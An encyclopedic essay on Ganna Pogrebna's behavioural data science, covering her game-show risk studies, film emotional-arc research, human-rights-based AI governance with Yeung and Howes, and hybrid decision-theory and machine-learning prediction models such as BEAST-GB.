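# Ganna Pogrebna's behavioural data science and its application to AI systems

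## From experiments on risky choice to a new field, 2006 to 2021

Behavioural data science combines behavioural science with computational methods to model, understand and predict the behaviour of people, algorithms and systems. Ganna Pogrebna, a British-Australian economist, has promoted the field under that name since at least 2019. She came to it from decision theory, the formal study of how people choose, or should choose, between options with uncertain outcomes. Her main claim is that software that predicts people's behaviour or advises them works better when its designers use what decision theorists know about choice. She also thinks the behaviour of algorithms themselves deserves study.

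Pogrebna took her doctorate at the University of Innsbruck and worked at Columbia, Bonn, Humboldt, Warwick and Birmingham before moving to Sydney. A March 2026 copy of her Wikipedia article, *Ganna Pogrebna*, lists her current posts as the David Trimble Chair in Leadership and Organisational Transformation at Queen's University Belfast, lead for behavioural data science at the Alan Turing Institute in London, an honorary chair at Sydney and a fellowship at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. The biography on her website, *About Ganna*, from 2025 or later, describes her as a research professor at Sydney and does not mention Belfast, probably because she wrote it before the move.

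### A sure 40 or a chance of 100

Many people would take 40 for certain over a coin flip that pays 100 or nothing, even though the flip pays 50 on average. Expected utility theory accounts for this by weighting each outcome's usefulness to the chooser by its probability. Economists often measure usefulness by the square root of the amount, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before. The sure amount is then worth √40 ≈ 6.32, and the gamble is worth 0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √0 = 5. A person with this utility function, whom decision theorists call risk averse, takes the 40 and would take any sure sum above 25, since √25 = 5.

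Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 as a description of what people actually do. In their account, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains. They also misweight probabilities, typically giving small chances too much weight and large ones too little. The reference point alone can change the choice. If the person already has the 40, swapping it for the coin flip means an even chance of gaining 60 or losing 40. If she values each gain or loss by the square root of its size, the swap is worth 0.5 × 7.75 − 0.5 × 6.32 = 0.71, so she accepts. If losses count double, it is worth 3.87 − 6.32 = −2.45, so she keeps her 40.

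Both theories imply that a person makes the same decision every time she faces the same choice, unless the options tie exactly. Blavatskyy (2007) pointed out that this is true of expected utility and nearly all its rivals. Real people sometimes choose differently when they face the same choice again. A stochastic choice model is a rule that turns a theory of preference into a probability of choosing each option. The common logistic rule calculates this probability as 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference in value between the options. Here d is 6.32 − 5 = 1.32, so the probability of taking the sure 40 is about 0.79. Most versions also include a number for how noisy the person's choices are. Multiplying d by 3, for less noisy choices, raises the probability to 0.98. Multiplying it by 0.2, for noisier ones, lowers it to 0.57, which is close to the 0.5 of random guessing.

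### Deal or No Deal

Laboratory experiments on risk are limited by small or imaginary stakes. Pogrebna and her regular co-author Pavlo Blavatskyy, then at the University of Zurich, avoided this problem by studying a television game show. In *Deal or No Deal*, a contestant holds a sealed box containing a cash prize, from one cent to €500,000 in the Italian version and from one penny to £250,000 in the British. She knows the list of prizes but not which one she has. She opens the other boxes one by one, removing their prizes from the list. Every few boxes, the show's "bank" offers to buy her box or let her exchange it for another sealed one.

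The show makes a good natural experiment, meaning a situation outside the laboratory in which chance sorts people into comparable groups. The odds are known, the money is real, and luck decides which prizes remain. The contestants vary far more in age and occupation than the undergraduates usually studied in laboratories, although they volunteer for the show. Blavatskyy and Pogrebna (2008), in *Risk Aversion When Gains Are Likely and Unlikely*, estimated that collecting the same data in a laboratory would cost around 9 million euros. Blavatskyy and Pogrebna (2006) had circulated a first version of the paper.

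Blavatskyy and Pogrebna tested a well-known finding from small-stakes experiments, that people tend to like gambles with unlikely gains and dislike gambles with likely ones. Tversky and Kahneman had reported in 1992 that subjects valued a gamble above its average payoff in 78% of cases when the chance of winning was under 10%, but in only 10% of cases when it was over 50%. Blavatskyy and Pogrebna examined 114 Italian and 256 British episodes at the point where five boxes remained. Some contestants had one large prize left, and so a 20% chance of holding it, while others had four, and so an 80% chance of holding one. "Large" meant above €500 or £750, where the on-screen list splits into two columns. The bank's offers followed the average of the remaining prizes, did not reveal the contents of the box and did not favour either group. If people are keener on unlikely gains, the contestants with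 a 20% chance should have turned the bank down more often.

| Contestants who refused the bank's offer | 20% chance of a large prize | 80% chance of a large prize |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 9 of 13 (69%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| United Kingdom | 16 of 23 (70%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |

Neither gap is statistically significant (p = 0.55 and 0.35). Blavatskyy and Pogrebna concluded that contestants had the same attitude to risk at both probabilities and took this as indirect support for expected utility theory when stakes are high.

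A sample of 81 people is small for that conclusion. In both countries the gap is in the direction prospect theory predicts. Pooling the countries gives refusal rates of 69% and 62%, with a rough 95% interval for the difference of −13 to +28 percentage points, so the data don't rule out a sizeable effect. A 20% chance is also not very unlikely, and the one "large" prize might be €10,000 rather than half a million.

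Post, van den Assem and colleagues (2008) studied the same show in their paper *Deal or No Deal?* and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that contestants became less risk averse after the game had gone much worse or much better than they expected, which favours prospect theory. The two results may be compatible. Contestants with one large prize left have had bad luck, while those with four have had good luck. If Post and colleagues are right, both groups in the table had become less risk averse, so similar refusal rates would be expected.

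The exchange offers also allowed a test of the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more once one owns it. In the classic experiment, students who had received a $6 mug wanted a median of $7 to part with it, while students without one would pay $3.50. In *Endowment effects?*, Blavatskyy and Pogrebna (2009) considered someone who may swap one sealed box for another. Expected utility theory implies that she should be indifferent, because every remaining prize is equally likely to be in either box. She should refuse under prospect theory, because a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, and with prizes of 10 and 100 left, a swap means an even chance of gaining or losing 90.

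The data covered 49 French, 100 Italian and 355 British episodes. Of the contestants who received an exchange offer, 73% in France, 47% in Italy and 43% in Britain accepted at least one. If everybody were loss averse about their box, nobody would swap, so Blavatskyy and Pogrebna called the endowment effect weak. The French figure is the least informative because French contestants who got any offer got about two each, and a person who decided by coin flip would accept at least one of two offers 75% of the time. Acceptance rates for first offers were similar, at 46% in France, 40% in Italy and 43% in Britain, and all were below half, so there was still some reluctance to swap. The Italian 40% would fit a population in which one contestant in five always keeps her box and the rest choose at random.

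The prospect theory prediction, however, holds only if the contestant treats the unknown prize in her own box as her reference point. If she measures gains and losses from a fixed sum instead, such as the prize she hopes to take home, she faces the same gamble before and after the swap, and prospect theory also implies indifference. As evidence that contestants felt they owned the prize, Blavatskyy and Pogrebna noted that 90% of the Italians who swapped did not open their old box straight away, as they might have done if they had thought it held a small prize, but this is suggestive at best. The swaps count against the version of prospect theory in which people feel they own a prize they have never seen.

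### Why the noise matters

The pair's argument about method is probably the more durable part of this work. In *Models of Stochastic Choice and Decision Theories*, Blavatskyy and Pogrebna (2007) combined seven decision theories with five stochastic choice models and tested how well each combination fitted the data. The stochastic models included "tremble" models, where a person knows what she prefers but chooses wrongly with a fixed probability; Fechner models, such as the logistic rule, where random error affects the comparison and mistakes are more common when the options are close in value; and random utility, where tastes change from one occasion to the next. The ranking of the seven theories changed with the stochastic model, and so did the estimates of people's tastes.

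The choice between 40 and 100 shows how this happens. Suppose a person takes the sure 40 in 79 out of 100 trials, and an analyst wants to estimate the exponent of her utility function, which is 0.5 for the square root. With the logistic rule above, the analyst estimates an exponent close to 0.5. With a tremble model, the analyst concludes that she slips 21% of the time, and any positive exponent below about 0.76 fits equally well, because all of them make the 40 the better option. The same choices therefore lead to quite different conclusions about her taste for risk. An economist who compares theories under a single noise rule may thus credit a theory with a good fit that is due to the rule.

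In the published version, Blavatskyy and Pogrebna (2010) reported that every theory fitted significantly better with random utility, or with a Fechner model whose errors are bounded and vary in size between gambles. Pogrebna later applied the idea to another old puzzle, preference reversal, in which the prices people put on gambles contradict their choices between them. Loomes and Pogrebna (2016) allowed for probabilistic preferences and showed that intransitive choice (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) is not the main cause.

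### Emotional arcs in film scripts

By that time she had largely moved on from laboratory experiments. These had usually involved several hundred people, and she wanted to know whether her models would work at scale, as she explained in AI Time Journal's *Interview with Ganna Pogrebna, Lead for Behavioral Data Science, Alan Turing Institute* (2020). In 2013 she took a job at the Warwick Manufacturing Group, a University of Warwick department that works with industry. Her first project there used data from smart-home sensors to predict consumer decisions.

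For *The Data Science of Hollywood* (Del Vecchio, Kharlamov and colleagues, 2018), Pogrebna and her three co-authors collected 156,568 film subtitle files from a public website. They removed duplicates, films without revenue figures, files from unranked uploaders and very short texts, which left 6,174 films. They used a sentiment dictionary to score each word −1, 0 or 1, and used the word scores to score each sentence. They then smoothed the sentence scores into a curve and sampled it at 100 points from the start of the film to the end.

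To group the curves they used k-means, an algorithm that sorts items into a fixed number of clusters so that each item lies close to its cluster's average. They settled on six clusters after trying between four and twelve, because fewer fitted badly and more produced lookalikes. The shapes match six that earlier researchers had reported for novels:

- a steady rise ("Rags to Riches")
- a steady fall ("Riches to Rags")
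- a fall and then a rise ("Man in a Hole")
- a rise and then a fall ("Icarus")
- rise, fall, rise ("Cinderella")
- fall, rise, fall ("Oedipus")

Man in a Hole films earned the most, averaging $37.5 million in domestic revenue against $32.6 million for the whole sample. In a regression, they earned $6.6 million more than all other films, a difference significant at the 0.1% level. IMDb users rated them slightly lower than other films (6.45 out of 10, against 6.52 overall) but rated and reviewed them more often. Del Vecchio and colleagues inferred that these films succeed because people talk about them, even if viewers don't like them more. That could be true, but a film that sells more tickets also has more viewers who can review it.

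The team also said that budgets could not explain the result, but their own figures weaken that claim. Among the 3,051 films with budget estimates, the advantage shrank to $5.2 million and was significant only at the 10% level (p = 0.055). Man in a Hole films had the largest budgets, about $3.7 million above the average of the rest, and each extra $1 million of budget was associated with roughly $1 million more in domestic revenue. Bigger budgets could therefore account for about three quarters of the advantage. When the team split the films into eight budget bands, the arc made no significant difference in any of them, and in four bands the Man in a Hole films earned less than the others.

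Even a solid correlation wouldn't justify rewriting a script to include a hole. Studios decide which scripts get money, stars and a good release date, and the scripts they favour may happen to share a shape. Unlike the game show's contestants, whom chance put into one group or the other, films weren't randomly assigned their arcs, and a larger sample wouldn't fix that. The "emotional arc" also leaves out music and images, because subtitles contain only words.

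### Defining the field

In a September 2019 interview for a series on behavioural economists, Pogrebna told van den Akker (2019) that she did not do pure behavioural economics and would call her work behavioural data science, since it cuts across behavioural science, computer science and business analytics. She gave a fuller account in Habit Weekly's *What Is Behavioral Data Science and How to Get into It?*, an undated article from about 2021 (it announces a Cambridge handbook of the field for 2021–2022, which came out in 2026). There she defines the field as combining psychology, economics, sociology and business with computer science, statistics, engineering and mathematics to "better model, understand and predict behavior".

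Pogrebna divides behavioural data science into three strands. Research on human behaviour adds data science to the established methods of psychology and decision theory, so that they can explain behaviour recorded in large datasets. Research on algorithmic behaviour combines two rather different activities. Some of it uses algorithms to predict behaviour, and some studies the algorithms themselves, because she thinks machines also show regularities and biases. Systems behaviour, the vaguest of the three, is about modelling networks, markets and cultures.

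Her case for leaving the laboratory is mostly about technology. Recommendation systems and decision aids have to anticipate what people like and where they need help in the messy conditions of everyday life. Her main example is the empty shelves of the COVID-19 pandemic. Retailers forecast demand for each product from past sales, panic buying broke the pattern, and planners who corrected the forecasts by hand made the problem worse. She blames algorithms that ignore decision theory and behavioural science, and proposes hybrid models that combine behavioural theory with machine learning (her own version is called anthropomorphic learning). The shortages show that forecasts based on past sales fail in a shock, but not that a behavioural model would have predicted the panic buying. The Habit Weekly article contains no such forecast.

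Pogrebna insists that behavioural data science is different from behavioural analytics, though she says people often confuse the two. In her usage, behavioural analytics deals only with consumers, while behavioural data science also covers algorithms and systems. The two differ more in scope than in method. By her definition, behavioural analytics would include the film study, which is about what cinema audiences will pay for, and most of her retail examples. The distinction matters more for the work on algorithms, which does not obviously belong to the study of consumers.

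### The Alan Turing Institute

Much of the field's promotion went through the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Pogrebna listed it as her affiliation on the film paper in June 2018. The earliest dated statement that she led behavioural data science there is van den Akker's introduction of September 2019, which also names her as the institute's lead for the University of Birmingham. None of her biographies gives a starting date.

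The behavioural data science group was a special interest group. The University of Bristol's *Alan Turing Interest Groups based in Bristol* describes such groups as a way for people to share ideas and knowledge in an area of data science. University researchers run them, and the lead's job was probably closer to organising a network than to directing a laboratory. According to Habit Weekly, the group held events throughout the year and produced educational podcasts and videos. In 2020, Pogrebna told AI Time Journal about the group and a podcast, *Data Driven Chat*, with guests from data science and related fields. Degree teaching happened elsewhere, in a dedicated master's at Warwick and a strand of the psychology master's at Amsterdam, though Pogrebna thought the Amsterdam programme was mostly behavioural analytics.

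It is unclear whether the group is still running after the institute's restructuring. The Wikipedia article cites the institute's page "Behavioural data science", which Wikipedia's editors last consulted in January 2023. The only later evidence comes from biographies. *About Ganna*, from 2025 or later, and the March 2026 copy of the Wikipedia article both describe Pogrebna in the present tense as the group's lead, but neither mentions any recent activity by the group.

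## Human rights as the standard for AI systems, from 2019

While Pogrebna was promoting behavioural data science at the Turing Institute, she worked with the legal scholar Karen Yeung and the computer scientist Andrew Howes on how to govern AI. In *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centred Design, Deliberation and Oversight* (2019), they argued that AI systems should have to comply with international human rights and that independent regulators should check that they do. The final version appeared in *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* in July 2020. The chapter draws much more on law and software engineering than on decision theory. The part closest to Pogrebna's own field is the call for better models of social systems, so that developers can anticipate the harm their products might do.

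### Ethics washing

By 2019 many technology firms and industry groups had published codes of AI ethics. Yeung and colleagues thought these codes were close to worthless. The codes relied on words like "fairness" and "transparency" without agreed meanings, so each firm could interpret them as it liked. The industry wrote the codes itself and had no obligation to consult the people its systems affect. Few codes acknowledged that values can conflict, and those that did offered little advice beyond asking an ethics expert. Hardly any included a means of enforcement.

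Ethics washing is critics' term for adopting voluntary ethical principles to look responsible while avoiding enforceable rules. *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance* (Su, 2022) gives the example of Google's AI principles, released in June 2018. Many people saw them as merely a reaction to the backlash against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone imagery.

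Yeung and colleagues accept that self-regulation sometimes works. American nuclear operators policed one another after the Three Mile Island accident because another accident anywhere would have hurt them all. Technology firms have the opposite incentive, since the first to market often wins most of it. This argument is plausible, but they also claim "overwhelming evidence" that the industry breaks its promises and cite only one parliamentary report, about Facebook, to support the claim.

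### The case for human rights

They give four reasons for using human rights instead. Human rights have had wide international recognition since the UN's Universal Declaration of 1948. They are also part of what makes a country a constitutional democracy, so people who want to keep that kind of society have a reason to build AI that respects them. Courts have an established method for resolving conflicts between rights. Finally, courts, public agencies and campaign groups already monitor violations, and in many countries victims can go to court.

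The paper illustrates the method with Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that 47 countries had ratified by then. Its first paragraph gives everyone freedom of expression. The second allows a state to restrict that freedom if the restriction has a basis in law, serves a listed purpose and is "necessary in a democratic society". The purposes include public safety, the prevention of crime and the protection of other people's rights. A restriction must also be proportionate, meaning it goes no further than it needs to.

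Suppose a country wants to stop political campaigns from using personal data to show each voter a different advert, as in the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The adverts are a form of expression, but voters also have rights to privacy and to free elections. A judge would first ask whether the restriction was set out in law. A minister's private request to Facebook would fail this test. She would then look for a permitted purpose, such as protecting the rights of others. Finally, she would compare the restriction with milder ones. A ban on all political adverts online would be harder to defend than a ban on targeting them with personal data.

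This gives designers more to work with than a list of values, but it doesn't make the answers predictable. In 2013, the European Court of Human Rights upheld Britain's ban on political advertising on television and radio by nine votes to eight.

### The four principles

Yeung and colleagues base their scheme on four principles, which they want written into law. Under the first, design and deliberation, developers would consider human rights from the earliest plans onwards. If a system posed a high risk to those rights, developers would have to discuss it with the people it would affect and redesign it, or change the business model, until the remaining risk was tolerable. Developers of low-risk systems would have lighter duties.

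The second principle, "assessment, testing and evaluation", would require developers to test the system, including the data it learns from, at every stage. If the threat to human rights was still disproportionate, they would have to drop the project in that form. After launch, they would file periodic reviews with a public authority and record adverse incidents, much as drug companies track side effects. After an incident, they would have to reassess the system and publicly register any changes.

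The third principle is independent oversight by a regulator with the money, expertise and legal powers to investigate and punish. Each developer would have to demonstrate to the regulator that its system complied, but the regulator would not prescribe technical details. This approach is modelled on the "safety case" used in offshore oil drilling, in which an operator identifies every major hazard, plans how to control it and defends the plan to a regulator, who can reject it. Inspectors later consult employees and check that the controls work. The operator also has a general duty to do whatever is reasonably practicable, so completing the paperwork does not excuse it for overlooking an obvious hazard. The regulator could require a licence before use for the most sensitive systems, such as facial recognition that governments use to identify people in public places.

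The paper mentions in a footnote that safety cases have critics. One concern is confirmation bias, since an operator who sets out to show that a rig is safe will tend to find evidence that it is. This may be a bigger problem for human rights, because a disproportionate invasion of privacy is harder to recognise than an explosion, and people can argue about it for years.

The fourth principle is traceability, evidence and proof. Developers would keep records of their design decisions and tests, and the system would log its operations, like an aircraft's flight recorder. Auditors would not need to understand every calculation, as long as the records let them hold somebody responsible.

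### COMPAS under the scheme

American courts use the program COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its developers built it for use after trial, but courts also use it before trial, for example in bail decisions. Commercial vendors of such programs have kept their algorithms secret as intellectual property. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentence even though the defendant could not see how COMPAS had calculated his score.

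Yeung and colleagues don't work through this example, but their principles imply roughly the following. Using COMPAS for bail would count as high-risk, because it affects the liberty of people whom no court has convicted. The developer would have to consult defendants, lawyers and judges, and test the program on pre-trial cases, since accuracy after conviction doesn't guarantee accuracy before it. It would then have to persuade the regulator that detaining people partly on the basis of a score was proportionate, and that a milder measure, such as regular reporting to a police station, would not be enough. The regulator could inspect the algorithm and the data despite the vendor's claim to secrecy. A log would record each defendant's inputs and score, so that the defendant's lawyer could challenge mistakes.

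Inspection may be the easiest of these to achieve. Police in Durham, England, used a program called HART in custody decisions. They had not opened it to public scrutiny but reportedly said they would show it to an "algorithmic regulator", which Britain didn't have.

### Limits and research agenda

Yeung and colleagues admitted that many of the tools they needed did not exist. The largest gap was in formal verification, where engineers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. Existing methods could not handle machine learning, because learned programs are very complex and some keep changing while in use. Yeung and colleagues expected verification for human rights to take many years of research. They also wrote that, for this reason, AI "is not used in safety critical systems". That claim was too strong even in 2019, when Tesla's Autopilot was already steering cars on public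 roads.

Other gaps looked easier to close. As far as the authors knew, nobody had applied penetration testing, in which hired attackers look for weaknesses, to AI systems. AI companies now do this routinely. Software engineers usually ask what customers and users want, and would also need to ask everyone else whose rights a system affects. Techniques for removing bias had not yet been used outside the laboratory. The scheme needs people who know both law and engineering, but few universities taught engineers and lawyers each other's subjects.

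Human rights do not cover every value that matters, even with better tools. Yeung and colleagues suspect that developers can turn privacy, due process and non-discrimination into software requirements fairly easily, but that doing the same for freedom of expression, conscience and association will be "fiendishly difficult". They expect firms to complain that the scheme would stifle innovation, and reply that limits on emissions created a market for cleaner technology. That example shows regulation can encourage innovation, but they do not estimate what their own scheme would cost.

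### Objections to a human-rights standard

In *Beyond a Human Rights–Based Approach to AI Governance*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha examined and rejected the main objections to basing AI governance on human rights. One objection is that human rights are too Western. *Global Governance of AI, Cultural Values and Human Rights* describes a long debate over whether they fail to accommodate local values. According to Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020), Smuha replies that countries from around the world agreed on the Universal Declaration through diplomacy. This is only a partial answer, since the UN had 58 members in 1948 and most of Africa was under colonial rule. A stronger reply is that most of today's states, including many former colonies, have since ratified UN human rights treaties. The objection still has some force against Yeung and colleagues, because they defend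 human rights partly as a foundation of liberal democracy, which won't persuade governments that don't want liberal democracy.

Another complaint is that human rights protect individuals at the expense of society. Smuha answers that healthy, educated and free individuals benefit everyone, and that most rights already allow for the common good, as Article 10 does. Harms spread across many people are harder to deal with. If targeted adverts change the vote of one person in a thousand, they may swing an election, yet hardly any voter could prove in court that she was a victim. The 2019 scheme is better suited to such harms than lawsuits are, because a regulator can consider the total effect before a system is launched.

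For engineers, the most serious objection to human rights is that they are too abstract. Smuha regards abstraction as an advantage, because broad principles can cover new technology and legislators can later turn them into precise rules. But even non-discrimination, which Yeung and colleagues put among the easier rights, is hard to turn into precise rules. Suppose a program like COMPAS predicts who will reoffend in two groups of 100 defendants. In group A, 50 would reoffend, and in group B, 20 would. The program flags 50 people in A and 20 in B, and in each group 60% of those flagged would reoffend. It also catches 60% of the reoffenders in each group, so it seems to treat the groups equally. Yet it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in A who would not reoffend (40%), and only 8 of the 80 in B (10%). As long as the reoffending rates differ, a program that makes such mistakes cannot equalise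 all three percentages. Somebody has to decide which matter most, and a developer who knows only that discrimination is illegal can't tell which to choose.

Su also warns that companies can co-opt human rights as easily as they co-opted ethics. If regulators measure compliance with indicators, firms may aim for good scores and everyone may stop discussing the underlying issue. Firms would then be regulating themselves again. Yeung and colleagues partly anticipate this. They intend their general duty of care to prevent box-ticking, and they say that a human rights expert must not act as a "hired gun" who certifies whatever her client builds. Still, the regulator would depend heavily on evidence the firms produce, so a weak or underfunded one could approve ethics washing under another name. Su concludes that human rights law has a place in governing AI but that people should temper their expectations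 of it.

### The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention

Two later legal texts contain much of the scheme. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act's most detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring, credit or policing. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, the body behind the European Convention on Human Rights, opened a separate treaty on AI for signature. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) reproduce the treaty's text.

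| Element of the 2019 scheme | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing risks to rights | Developers must manage risks and test; most public bodies must assess the effect on rights before use | States must ensure risk assessment, with testing "where appropriate" |
| Consulting affected people | No general duty | "Where appropriate" |
| Independent regulator | National authorities can investigate and fine | States must provide independent oversight with adequate powers |
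| Convincing a regulator before launch | Not for most stand-alone systems | No such duty |
| Records | Documentation and logs | Documentation |

This overlap doesn't mean that legislators took their ideas from the chapter. Risk assessments, records and regulators were familiar tools, as its authors stress.

The most important omission is the safety case. Most developers of stand-alone high-risk systems will check their own compliance with the AI Act, and the authorities can step in later. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) adds that official technical standards will create a "presumption of conformity" for developers who follow them. A standards committee will therefore decide much of what compliance means in practice, whereas Yeung and colleagues wanted public deliberation.

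Both texts also have large exemptions. Neither covers defence, and states need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security. For private companies, each state can either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows that Norway chose the principles and Ukraine the other measures. The campaign group Access Now complains in *UN Global Digital Compact* that the exceptions in the Act and the convention "make a mockery" of their claim to protect rights. That seems too harsh on the AI Act's rules for documentation and testing, which go well beyond any voluntary code, but it is fair about the national security exemptions, because surveillance can do the most damage to rights there.

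Neither text fully applies yet. The AI Act's first bans took effect in February 2025. Its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due in August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027. The National Law Review reports that the regulation that delayed them came into force on 27 July 2026. The assessment of effects on rights was also due to move to 2 December 2027, according to Agent Liability EU's *Digital Omnibus AI Act Delay Explained 2026* (2026), published before the amendment passed. A European police force that buys a program like HART today therefore doesn't have to meet those requirements yet.

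The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). It has declared that it will apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, but two months after ratifying, it postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch treaty register listed 21 signatories, including Britain, Japan and the United States, but only the EU had ratified. The convention therefore cannot take effect before February 2027.

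## Anthropomorphic learning and the case for putting decision theory into AI

Pogrebna wrote with Yeung and Howes about how regulators should check AI systems, and she has made her own proposal for how developers should build them. In *Anthropomorphic learning*, the abstract of a plenary talk at a modelling conference in Sydney, Pogrebna (2021) argued that AI often mispredicts people because its algorithms "tend to ignore existing insights from decision theory and behavioural science".

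Her example there is online shopping. Sites such as Amazon suggest products to customers, and she writes that very few people find the suggestions helpful. She cites no survey for this, and a poor suggestion can have other causes. The shop may not know that a purchase was a gift, or it may promote whatever earns it the most.

Panic buying, which she used as an example elsewhere, has somewhat better support. Richard Bentall and colleagues at the University of Sheffield drew on theories of animal foraging to model which people over-purchase in a crisis. Data from the pandemic largely supported the model, according to *New psychological model predicts who panic-buys during times of crisis* (2021). But a retailer needs to know which products will run out and when. McGill University's magazine Delve reported that another team used statistics and machine learning to detect panic buying. Neither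 result shows which approach works better for a retailer.

Pogrebna's remedy is anthropomorphic learning, her version of the hybrid model. The name does not mean that she treats machines as human. She makes four claims for the method:

- it is explainable
- it is traceable
- it needs smaller training sets
- it generally predicts more accurately than existing algorithms

She does not define the first two. She comes closest to explaining them in her article for Habit Weekly, where she writes that a deep learning model may accurately predict which product people will choose, but a hybrid model can also identify what drives their preferences.

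### How a hybrid model works

For example, people might choose between a sure 40 and a coin flip for 100 or nothing. The developer first calculates a theory's prediction. With square-root utility and the logistic rule, the theory predicts that 79% of people will take the 40. The remaining figures in this example are invented. If 65% of people in an experiment actually take the 40, the prediction is 14 percentage points too high.

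The developer repeats this for several hundred other choices. For each one, she gives a learning algorithm the prizes, the probabilities, the theory's prediction and the share of people who took the safe option. The algorithm looks for patterns in the theory's errors. It might find that the theory overestimates this share by 12 percentage points, on average, whenever the top prize is more than twice the sure amount. It would then predict 67% for the original choice instead of 79%.

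The test uses choices the algorithm has not seen, such as a sure 30 against a coin flip for 80 or nothing. The theory predicts that 73% of people will take the 30, and the hybrid predicts 61%. If 64% take it, the theory is off by 9 points and the hybrid by 3. The developer should also test an algorithm that never received the theory's prediction, because otherwise she can't tell whether the theory contributed anything.

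Gradient boosting, a common choice of algorithm, learns from errors by building many small decision trees one after another, each of which predicts the errors that the earlier ones left. Another way to build a hybrid is to train a neural network first on a theory's predictions for thousands of artificial gambles and then on real choices. Bourgin and colleagues proposed this in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019).

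### Pogrebna's own evidence

Pogrebna's 2021 abstract does not name a dataset or a rival algorithm, or give a score. The performance claim also varies between sources, and each version would need its own test. In the abstract, she says the method "generally" outperforms existing algorithms, while in Habit Weekly she says it "often" does so in retail. According to a page from Charles Sturt University, where she later led an AI institute, it often outperforms deep learning.

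*The Cambridge Handbook of Behavioural Data Science* (2026), which Pogrebna edited with the psychologist Thomas Hills, has a chapter on the method, "Anthropomorphic learning: hybrid modelling approaches combining decision theory and machine learning". The publisher's summary and table of contents give no results, so the support for her public claim about accuracy comes from summaries.

Other researchers have tested their own hybrids, and their results are the best available evidence on the general idea. Accuracy is only part of the assessment, because a model that predicts well may still need a great deal of data, or may need little data but be wrong about why people chose as they did.

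### BEAST-GB

The most successful hybrid so far uses BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), a theory in which people weigh each option's average payoff together with a few outcomes they imagine. Some of these imagined outcomes follow the stated odds, while others are biased, for example towards the worst case. In the choice between a certain 40 and a coin flip for 100, the average favours the coin flip, but a person who imagines the worst will prefer the 40.

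BEAST-GB feeds a gradient boosting algorithm BEAST's prediction, a description of the gambles and 13 features that reflect the theory's assumptions. It won a 2018 choice-prediction competition, which Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019) describe in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*. The organisers published people's choices in 210 problems and asked entrants to predict the choices in 60 more. Participants faced each problem 25 times and learned the outcomes from the sixth round onwards. Twenty teams or individuals entered models. Five of the paper's twelve authors built the winner and five others ran the competition, but entrants had to submit their code before they saw the test problems.

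In the paper, a model's accuracy score is the number of people one would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model does. The winner, BEAST-GB, scored about 24. The runner-up, a version of BEAST without any machine learning, scored 23, which was not significantly lower. The only entry that used no behavioural theory scored 15 and came 16th, significantly behind the winner.

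This is good evidence for using a theory, although a single theory-free entry is a small sample of what machine learning could do. It is much weaker evidence for the hybrid, since the theory alone did almost as well.

The developer's choice of theory also matters. Plonsky and colleagues compared several theories on 48 problems in which people received no feedback. BEAST scored 15.2 alone and 16.8 as an input to a learning algorithm. Prospect theory with a stochastic choice model scored 7.2 alone and 7.6 as an input. Without the stochastic model, it scored only 1.0 alone. The comparison somewhat favours BEAST, which had learned from additional problems, but the gap is large. The fall from 7.2 to 1.0 supports Blavatskyy and Pogrebna's 2007 argument that the treatment of noise can matter as much as the theory. But the results also somewhat weaken the case for starting from decision theory, because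 the field's best-known theory was a poor input. *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations and the Potential Benefit of Prediction Competitions* suggests a reason: researchers may keep the same assumptions for decades, even when others would predict better, because reviewers expect them.

In the final version of the paper, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) reported that BEAST-GB also beat neural networks on two large datasets, as well as dozens of behavioural models. The competition's training set was small, so this result suggests that theory can still help when there is more data. It is the strongest support for Pogrebna's accuracy claim, but it concerns choices between gambles with stated prizes and, usually, stated odds, and shoppers are rarely given either.

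### Lotteries in words

Marantz and Plonsky (2025), in *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, studied choices a step closer to those of everyday life. A large language model, an AI system that learns from text to interpret and produce language, described 1,000 pairs of gambles without using numbers. One option, for instance, might be described as appealing "for its consistency" but unable to offer "any surprisingly high rewards". About 31 people chose from each pair, and their bonus depended on the gambles' actual payoffs.

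The researchers trained models on 900 pairs and tested them on the other 100. They made several of the models by fine-tuning GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI language model, that is, by training it further on examples of a particular task. The typical error below is the square root of the mean squared error, in percentage points.

| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on word problems and real choices between numerical gambles | 10.5 |
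| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on word problems only | 11.0 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on word problems and BEAST's predictions | 11.1 |
| Language model without fine-tuning | 13.0 |
| Language model playing "personalities" based on BEAST | 14.8 |
| BEAST features that a language model extracted from the text | 19.9 |

None of the three attempts to add theory here improved the predictions, and two made them clearly worse. The best predictions also had little room to improve, because with 31 people per problem, chance alone would put even a perfect forecast off by 7 to 9 points on most problems.

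The result is a problem for hybrids because they start by calculating a theory's prediction, and BEAST can't make one without prizes and probabilities. The language model had to estimate what BEAST would predict from a vague sentence, and its estimates seem to have been poor. Marantz and Plonsky tested only BEAST, so another theory might do better. Plonsky also led the work on BEAST-GB, so he had no obvious reason to want theory to fail.

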